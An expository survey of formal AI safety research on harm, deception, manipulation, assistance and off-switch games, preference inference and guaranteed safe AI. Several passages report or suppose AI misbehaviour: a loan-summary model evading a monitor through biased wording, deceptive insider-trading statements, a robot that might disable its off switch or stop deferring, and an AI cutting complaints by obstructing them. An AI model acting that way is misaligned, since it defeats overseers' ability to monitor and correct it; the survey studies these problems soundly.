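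Richens and colleagues reply that holding facts fixed can lead to blaming the wrong person. In their example, a soldier is drowning within range of two enemy sharpshooters. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, and no choice open to the officer could have saved him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him by staying put.

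Two more of their examples suggest that no formula could identify harm in every case from the causal model alone. In one, a thief steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents a more skilful thief from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and that Alice did not, but the two stories have the same causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that anyone asking about harm must specify whether they mean the act's direct effect or its overall effect.

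### Who chooses the default

The two groups also disagree about whether the default should be an action, as Richens and colleagues have it, or a utility, as Beckers and colleagues do. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the original illness. Beckers and colleagues argue that the standard drug is the obvious default action, which would mean the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is a baseline for comparison, not a recommendation, and that people who ask whether the drug was harmful usually mean compared with no drug.

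Neither group offers a general rule for choosing the default, and both consider this freedom an advantage. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a customer decides not to tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default is that they receive one, so the customer harms the waiter. In parts of Europe, the same decision harms nobody, even though the causal model and the utilities are identical.

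The classification of harm also depends on which actions the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe an automated car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. The car is programmed on the assumption that its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into a safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and doing nothing would have been worse. Beckers and colleagues classify this as harm but not "strict harm", and say that the manufacturer could argue that it was justified. Bob claims that he could have swerved around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. Adding that option to the model turns the injury into strict harm, provided that Bob is right about his driving. The definition makes the disagreement precise, but resolving it requires predicting what Bob would have done.

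Later work makes these choices differently. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an action that is better on average with an alternative, rather than with a fixed default, and calculates the proportion of people who would have done better with the alternative. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) calculates harm from the AI's internal model of the world, so an AI with a false model could do damage that does not count as harm by its own calculation.

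### Intention and belief without reading minds

Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. A formal definition therefore needs an account of intention and belief that applies to machines.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define an agent as intending an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action as good for the agent as the one it chose. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so its destruction is a side effect that he foresees but does not intend. The full definition also covers agents with several reasons for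 acting and outcomes that they intend only in certain circumstances.

Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli used an earlier version of this idea to define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) explain in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, S deceives T about a statement if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
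2. T believes the statement, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the statement.

The definition of belief also refers only to behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and if it would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false.

In a simple example game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller therefore earns 1 point by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends.

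The opponent does not attack, which is how it would act if it had seen that the signaller was strong. It would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and earn 3 points, so it defends in order to prevent an attack. The third condition also holds, because the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak and so, by the behavioural test, has no belief about its own strength. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a deceiver must privately maintain an accurate picture of the facts.

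Applying the definition to a person requires knowing what they would have done if they had learned the truth. In the game, this can be worked out from the opponent's payoffs. A chatbot's developers would need a model of each user's choices, or experiments that reveal the truth to some users and not to others. The definition also excludes false beliefs that don't affect a decision. If a chatbot falsely tells a user that a medicine is sugar-free, and the user would have taken it anyway, by this definition the user has no belief about the sugar and the chatbot has not deceived them.

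### Experiments on deception since 2023

Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways to prevent deception in toy games. One method trained the signaller as if it could not influence the opponent. The other, a shield, checked each new policy in every possible situation and rejected it if it was deceptive in any of them. Both methods produced honest play in a game of attack and defence. In another game, the signaller could earn points only by influencing a partner's bet. With the first method, the signaller learned nothing, because that method rules out helpful influence along with deception. With the shield, it learned the best honest policy.

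These games lasted one step, the other player never adapted, and the second game had only six situations to check. The shield also needed a safe policy to start from. Sahbane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and warn that an exhaustive check might be intractable for realistic problems.

Ward and colleagues later gave a behavioural definition of intention and used it to assess language models and agents that learn by trial and error. This definition matches their original one if the agent always chooses optimally and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Language models may not meet these conditions. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because applying that label requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals.

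Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that writes summaries of loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to hide its bias, or it might just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the circumstances to see whether the behaviour changes, as one might test whether a dog that whines to go out keeps trying when its owner is clearly sceptical. They also consider it unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character is deceiving anyone.

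Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes a similar point with two coins. One determines whether a program says it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it says it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the program says it will trade and conceal the fact, although nothing in it favours concealment. In experiments on two families of language models, Shkolnikov found behaviour that looked deceptive but lacked the proposed mechanism. Other tests gave direct evidence that what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference for deceiving. This evidence does not show that the model developed the strategy independently, as it may have come from the prompt or the training data.

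Some researchers avoid the question of what the model intends. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. The first definition is easier to test on a machine, but researchers still have to find out what the person believed.

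### Four components of manipulation

Manipulation need not involve falsehood. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to stop a friend from boarding a plane by talking about real recent crashes. Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find problems with measuring each.

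A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. In a causal diagram, the incentive appears as a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person. Drawing the diagram is difficult because nobody knows exactly how to distinguish a person's beliefs from their preferences, or whether the system represents them separately. A system may fail to act on an incentive, or manipulate someone by accident without one.

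Intent separates accidents from systematic behaviour, but many tests for it require knowing the system's goals and its model of the world, which are hard to extract from a language model. Intent may also fail to identify manipulation. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that is rewarded whenever a user watches something, and it earns the same reward for showing addictive content as for showing what the user likes. By their definition, it intends the user to watch in both cases, so this intention does not distinguish the manipulative policy from the helpful one.

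Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to influence them. Researchers can ask people whether they are aware of this, but they may misunderstand the system, and the question may prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear what people must be unaware of for influence to count as covert, since a user may know that a recommender exists without knowing what it optimises. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) considers covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

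Measuring harm again requires a default for comparison. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender would mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform at all. People's views also change without any recommender, and those changes may be good or bad. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid such judgements, but the definition would then include software that chooses maths exercises to help a student learn.

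Recent tests use narrower measures. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines harmful manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) measures changes in people's beliefs to test whether an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics can protect users. Belief change is easy to measure, but honest arguments also change beliefs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. A before-and-after questionnaire cannot establish whether a belief changed in this way.

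### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI without settling these questions. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, began to apply on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted guidelines on it, which are not binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. A practice is illegal only if it meets all of the ban's conditions, according to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox. The table compares these conditions with Carroll and colleagues' components.

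| Component | Closest condition in the ban |
|---|---|
| Incentives | none |
| Intent | "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques |
| Covertness | subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" |
| Harm | significant harm is reasonably likely |

The ban also requires that the system have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour. This wording, which Inside Privacy quotes in *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers distortion that nobody intended. However, the technique must be subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission counts techniques as purposefully manipulative if they are designed to influence behaviour or objectively aim to do so, and that incidental manipulation may not qualify. A chatbot that learned to flatter users because flattery earned high ratings would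 be hard to classify, since training reinforced the technique but its developers never chose it.

The distortion must impair people's ability to make an informed decision and, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises it, cause a decision "they would not otherwise have made". This condition is counterfactual, so it raises the same difficulty as the drug trials. Suppose a company randomly assigns customers to an ordinary chatbot or a manipulative one, and 30% of the first group and 50% of the second buy a harmful product. Between 20% and 50% of the second group then bought the product but would not have done so after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The experiment can show that the manipulative chatbot distorted the behaviour of a group, which the ban covers, but not which customers it affected. It also treats the ordinary chatbot as the default, and a regulator might prefer to compare the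 manipulative one with no chatbot.

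## Human preferences as the specification

Richens and colleagues' definition of harm takes a utility function as given, so someone first has to write down how good each outcome is for the person affected. Some AI researchers propose instead that the machine's goal should be to satisfy the human's preferences, which the machine has to infer from the human's behaviour. Designers then don't have to specify those preferences, but they do need a model of how preferences relate to behaviour, and any guarantee depends on that model.

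### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the proposal as an assistance game between a human and a robot. A fixed parameter θ describes the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ, but both players know the initial probability of each possible value. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and then see what the other did. They receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected sum of these rewards, with later rewards discounted.

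In the shared-control wheelchair, the user's inferred strategy was used to predict commands. Here, the human's inferred preferences become the robot's goal, which it pursues on the human's behalf. If the robot sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person, without wanting any itself.

The human and the robot share a reward, so the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the group's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, the robot initially treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and it assumes that the human always makes the most valuable items.

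| Human makes | Value | Robot infers | Robot makes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.04 | θ is above 0.5, and 0.75 on average | 90 paperclips | 46.8 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | θ is exactly 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 |

The human does better by giving up 0.04 now to gain 3.2 later, but this violates the robot's assumption that the human makes the most valuable items. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if the robot weren't there is generally not the best way to teach it, and they tell designers to expect users to behave differently.

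Games with private information are usually extremely hard to solve. This one is easier because θ is the only private information, so the robot can base its decisions on the current state and its current beliefs about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) exponentially reduces the computation needed and drops the requirement that the human be rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the human teaches and the robot interprets the behaviour as teaching. Because the human's behaviour is itself calculated, these solutions cannot show whether real people would teach this way.

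### The noisy-choice model

Real people don't always choose what is best for them, and a robot that assumed they did could draw a wrong conclusion from a single slip. The standard human model therefore makes better options more likely without making them certain:

P(option) = e^(β × value of option) / sum of e^(β × value) over all options

If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they choose the best option more reliably. With two options whose values differ by d, the chance of choosing the better one is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). If β is 1, this chance is 73% when d is 1 and 99.3% when d is 5, so the model predicts that large mistakes are rare.

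A robot can use the formula in reverse to infer preferences. Suppose it is told that a visitor prefers either tea or coffee by a margin of 1, and it starts by assigning both possibilities equal probability. With β at 1, each choice of tea multiplies the odds that the visitor prefers tea by e, or about 2.7. After three choices of tea, the odds are about 20 to 1.

This inference goes wrong if the visitor's errors are not random. If a visitor prefers coffee but always takes the nearest cup, which holds tea, the robot becomes more confident each day that the visitor prefers tea. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people deviate from the best choice in systematic ways, such as misjudging very high and very low probabilities and reacting differently to the same choice when it is described differently.

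### The off-switch game

An assistance game can give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means announcing the action and letting the human allow it or switch the robot off.

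Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to a human who always decides correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not, which is worth 6. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

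| Human's error rate | Acting at once | Deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | defer |
| 0.1 | 2 | 5 | defer |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | equal |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | act |

More generally, if the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. A robot that is 60% sure defers to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure defers only to someone who errs less than 1%.

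Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, deferring to the human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. They don't think deference is always desirable. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

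Designers could try to keep the robot deferential by making it very unsure of what people want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. The robot also relies on its own estimate of e, the human's error rate. If the human errs 5% of the time but the robot's estimate is 45%, the robot acts at once and gets 2 on average, although deferring would have been worth 5.5. The model leaves out other ways of learning what the human wants. If the robot had such alternatives, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

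Later papers relax some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot may have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let a human of limited rationality send the machine messages about their preferences, though sending them may lower the human's utility. They show that the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility, but the last row of the table shows that uncertainty is not enough.

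*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to many steps, and at each step an AI agent either acts or asks. The agent asks because of rewards it has learned, so its designers don't have to build in uncertainty about what the human wants, but they must ensure that the learned rewards favour asking when it matters.

### Any preference can fit the same behaviour

All these robots start from a model of how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a robot cannot learn both a person's preferences and the person's typical mistakes from behaviour alone, although that would be better than starting from a model.

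They divide a person into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, the procedure that turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Suppose Dana always takes the stairs and never the lift. At least three accounts fit:

| What Dana wants | How Dana chooses |
|---|---|
| to take the stairs | picks the best option |
| to take the lift | picks the worst option |
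| nothing in particular | takes the stairs regardless of any wants |

The proof generalises the last row. For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour, so every reward fits the behaviour. Watching Dana for longer doesn't help, because the accounts agree on what Dana would do in every situation. Asking Dana doesn't help either, because the answer is also behaviour. For example, a Dana who always picks the worst option would give a misleading answer.

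Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the account. Suppose a program writes out the sensible account of a person, with all their real wants and biases. A few extra instructions turn it into a program for an absurd account:

- Work out the person's behaviour, then write a planner that always produces it and a reward that is always zero.
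- Work out the behaviour, then write a reward of 1 for doing exactly that and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
- Reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planner reverse it back before using it.

These instructions are equally short however complicated the person is. An absurd account therefore never needs a much longer program than the sensible one, so a preference for short programs cannot rule it out. This part of the result is proved, but the proof assumes a programming language in which such operations are short.

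Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible account is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to separate wants from errors and specify how large each error is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details and label them as mistakes, whereas a description of the behaviour alone would not need the labels. If this argument is right, a robot that looked for the simplest account would favour an absurd one over the sensible one.

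The solution is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people probably want or how they probably err that observation cannot establish. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The noisy-choice model is one such assumption. Nobody in that model systematically picks the worse option, which rules out the possibility that Dana prefers the lift but also rules out real biases.

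Researchers could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice matches Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and believe that her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe from his confident play that he has the winning hand. If Alice were a program, researchers could check her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human, they would have to interpret what goes on in the brain, which requires assumptions of its own.

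Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of their limited time, memory and attention. Many biases then follow from this single principle, and a robot can give more weight to decisions that someone thought about for longer. They say this may avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version in which biases were good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. They objected that this version seems extremely difficult to apply and assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

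The theorem therefore shows that someone has to supply the part of the specification that defines what counts as a human mistake, but not that machines cannot learn what people want.

### How wrong may the human model be?

No such account will be exactly right, so its usefulness depends on how much a small error matters. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between the true reward and the inferred one by comparing how they rank all possible strategies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated, and 1 if the rankings are opposite.

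An error in β is harmless if the robot has the person's exact choice probabilities. If the robot assumes a β of 2 and the true β is 1, it infers values half as large as the real ones, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

Errors in the observed behaviour are more serious. If β is 1 and the visitor prefers tea by 0.02, the noisy-choice formula gives a 50.5% chance of choosing tea. If the visitor prefers coffee by 0.02, the chance is 49.5%, so an observation error of one percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that under very mild conditions, no human model in which behaviour varies continuously with preferences can exclude such reversals, however small the observation error. A reversal does little harm if the visitor barely cares which drink it is, but a visitor who prefers tea by 2 and has a β of 0.01 would behave in exactly the same way.

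They also prove that any error in the discount rate, which determines how much less people value later rewards, can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. Suppose the robot assumes that people value each reward at 99% of what it would be worth one step earlier. Consider a bonus of 9,900 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving it one step later. The penalty counts for 9,900 at the time of entry, so it cancels the bonus and the two don't affect behaviour. The robot could include both in the inferred reward without making any wrong prediction. But if the person's true figure is 98%, the penalty counts for only 9,800. Each visit would then be worth 100 under the inferred reward, and a robot trying to help might keep sending the person to a room they have no interest in.

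Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so the robot's figure will almost certainly be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors in the robot's model of how actions change the world.

These results describe the worst case. A robot that considered only simple rewards would probably never infer a reward of 9,900 for entering a room. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards, though the restricted set must still contain the true one. They also suggest combining behaviour with other kinds of data. Their theorems don't show how often inference fails in practice, but they do mean that a nearly right human model is not enough for a guarantee.

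### Robots that doubt their own model

A robot can also watch for signs that its human model is failing. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) keep the noisy-choice formula but reinterpret β as the robot's confidence in its model, which the robot updates after every observed movement. If a person's movements look irrational, the robot takes this as evidence that its model is missing something, such as an obstacle the robot cannot see. When its confidence is low, the robot spreads its prediction over more of the room and keeps its distance from the person.

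A simplified example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose the robot considers two values of β, 10 and 0.05, equally likely. The person can walk straight to the goal or step aside, and stepping aside is worse by 0.5. If β is 10, the person steps aside with a probability of only 0.7%. If β is 0.05, the probability is 49%. One sidestep therefore cuts the probability of the higher value from 50% to about 1%. Each straight step then roughly doubles the odds in its favour, so it takes seven to get back above 50%. (The real system considers about ten values and gradually discounts old observations.)

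The group recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter (a small four-rotor drone) crossing the same space. They compared the adaptive method with two that kept β fixed, one at 10 and the other at 0.05.

| Situation | Distance from the person | Drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks straight to a known goal | similar for all three | adaptive about as fast as the others |
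| Person avoids a coffee spill unknown to the drone | adaptive stays furthest away | adaptive fastest |
| Person also walks to a goal unknown to the drone | similar for all three | adaptive fastest by several seconds |

The people in the recordings could not react to the simulated drone, and the method assumes that they wouldn't. The group also flew a real drone around a person as a demonstration.

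The safety guarantee combines a worst-case bound on how far the drone strays from its planned path with a limit on the predicted probability of a collision, which was 1% in the tests. To save time, the program checks this limit separately for each moment of the flight, so a path with a 1% risk at each of several moments would pass, even though its total risk could be higher. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic, but expect frequent replanning to make up for it. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration to speed up the approach's predictions.

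A drone that doubts its model of a person can be more careful by flying further away, but in the off-switch game doubt can make a robot less careful. As β approaches 0, the robot treats the human's decisions as increasingly random, with an error rate approaching 0.5. In the example above, it then stops deferring and acts on its own. A robot that doubts a person's judgement therefore needs a separate rule requiring it to defer anyway.

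### Preferences that change under the system's influence

In the assistance game, θ never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when θ can change and the AI system can influence it. In the paper's main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates this −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further item +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

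Counting only Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but that rule fails in other cases. If Bob were already a believer when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him one. If Derek's greatest ambition were to be a poet, the system would push him to become one and stay one, even if he found he hated it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find problems with all of them. The table shows five.

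| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| the person at each moment | rewards making the person easier to please |
| the person at the end | ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| the person at the start | can lock in views the person might have outgrown |
| the person as they would have become without the system | gives up on helping the person improve beyond that |
| every possible version of the person, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | may leave inaction as the only option |

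Planning fewer steps ahead would protect Bob, but it would not remove every incentive to influence people. For instance, a short-sighted system is more likely to use clickbait, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

The mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right rule. Carroll and colleagues show that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same structure as Bob's. Definitions of harm have the same problem.

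Observation cannot settle whether Bob's conversion changed his preferences or left them fixed and made him less rational, because his behaviour fits both accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann explore the second account, and count an action as overriding people's preferences if it leads them to act badly by their own standards. But if people are irrational to begin with, a robot that fully optimised their preferences would have a reason to take control away from them.

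Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wishes change without any theory of whose wishes count, and the group thinks AI assistants might reach similarly acceptable compromises. That would be useful, but a verifier can't check whether a compromise is acceptable without a definition of "acceptable".

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to representing human preferences as a reward function at all. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equal. People sometimes have no such ranking. Someone choosing between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom may be unable to say that either is better or that they are equally good. A machine that assigned numbers anyway could steer the person towards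 a choice they had not made.

Rewards that depend only on the current state and action also cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what someone said earlier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a utility function over whole histories can express this wish, but point out that using one makes preferences even harder to infer. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, or may value exactly that sequence of purchases and nothing else. They suggest temporal logic as one alternative, since it can express promises and still has enough structure for a machine to learn such preferences from behaviour.

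Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, and a list of preferences omits those reasons. A preference may also be unacceptable, in which case satisfying it would not make the machine's behaviour right. They propose aligning each AI system with standards for its social role, such as what makes a good assistant, and they want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate those standards.

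The rules that experts wrote for a dressing robot are a small example of such standards, and those rules had problems too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal therefore changes what has to be specified but doesn't make it easy to specify. A robot that learned the standards from human judgements would again need a model of how those judgements can be wrong.

They accept that learning a reward can be adequate for systems with a narrow purpose, where people are willing to weigh everything that matters on a single scale. Weighing paperclips against staples meets that condition, and choosing which cup a robot arm should reach for probably does too. A general-purpose assistant does not meet it, because its users want different things in different roles and sometimes haven't yet decided what they want.

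## Proposals to prove general AI systems safe

The designers of a general-purpose assistant could list outcomes that it must never cause and prove that it never causes them, instead of specifying everything that users want. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes this for AI systems of every kind, including ones more intelligent than people. The 17 researchers include Halpern, who co-wrote a causal definition of harm, and Skalse and Abate, who proved how large a robot's errors can be when its model of human behaviour is slightly wrong.

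Proponents of these proposals argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in general AI systems. ChatGPT was tested for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

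### World model, specification and verifier

In a guaranteed safe system, a world model predicts how each output of the AI would affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The robot arm was verified in the same way, but here the world model must cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification.

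For each component, Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table shows some of the levels.

| | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
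| Specification | 0: none | 4: logical rules that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: random tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The arm's rule about touching hands would be at Level 3 for specifications, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties. The dressing robot's curtain rule would be at Level 4, because it depends on a learned detector of distress. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at Level 8 or above. At Level 8, a test program can calculate, after any finite run, how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

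Engineers can mix levels within one system, using a rigorous model of the sensors and a weaker one of the people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable, since such a model would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). They suggest giving the verifier a set of actions each person might take and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. The arm's designers did this when they assumed the hand could make any movement slower than V.

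For a chatbot, this set is hard to choose. Suppose someone asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. No useful answer passes if the set includes a reader who wants to poison a neighbour, but the guarantee does not cover poisoning if the set leaves that reader out. The designers could instead assign probabilities to the different readers, but they would need to know what proportion of the people who ask intend to poison someone.

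The world model will also contain errors, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to reflect them. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, so a proven specification holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this minimum probability is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

### Harm as wise people would judge it

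One specification Dalrymple and colleagues consider is that an AI should never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. They acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally, and point to the causal definitions as a start.

Even with a definition of harm, a rule against harmful advice is difficult to apply to a chatbot, because the effect of the advice depends on many facts about the user and the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People would disagree about borderline cases under either rule.

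Designers could use something easier to measure in place of harm, such as the number of complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such proxies can fail once an AI optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. An AI that is good at planning might reduce complaints by making it harder to complain. A rough definition of harm that is good enough for a simple machine might therefore be dangerous for a more capable one.

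They also mention defining harm by how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. This makes harm an unobserved variable in the world model, but the model then has to predict the group's verdicts. Developers could convene a real panel, train a program on its decisions and test the program on new cases. A good result would show that the program can predict the panel's decisions, but not that the panel was wise or how it would judge unfamiliar situations. The definition also needs a rule for cases in which wise people disagree.

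Another approach is to require more than safety needs, for example that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world. This is easier to define than harm, but it rules out most uses of an assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. An AI could completely satisfy "keep the risk of injury below one in a million", but not a demand for as much human happiness as possible. They say that society would ideally decide through collective deliberation which risks are acceptable.

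The worked examples are sketched in words. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", but the world model covers only the layouts of homes, the household tasks and the robot's constraints, with no description of the residents. The self-driving car example does require models of people and their preferences, and engineers would learn parts of the world model from data.

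### Proofs that start from physics

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, both members of the group, made the stronger claim in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, engineers would begin with simple parts such as sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. They would then combine these parts into larger systems, whose proofs would build on those of the parts. In important places, ordinary verified programs would replace neural networks. AI could write these programs or extract them from a trained network.

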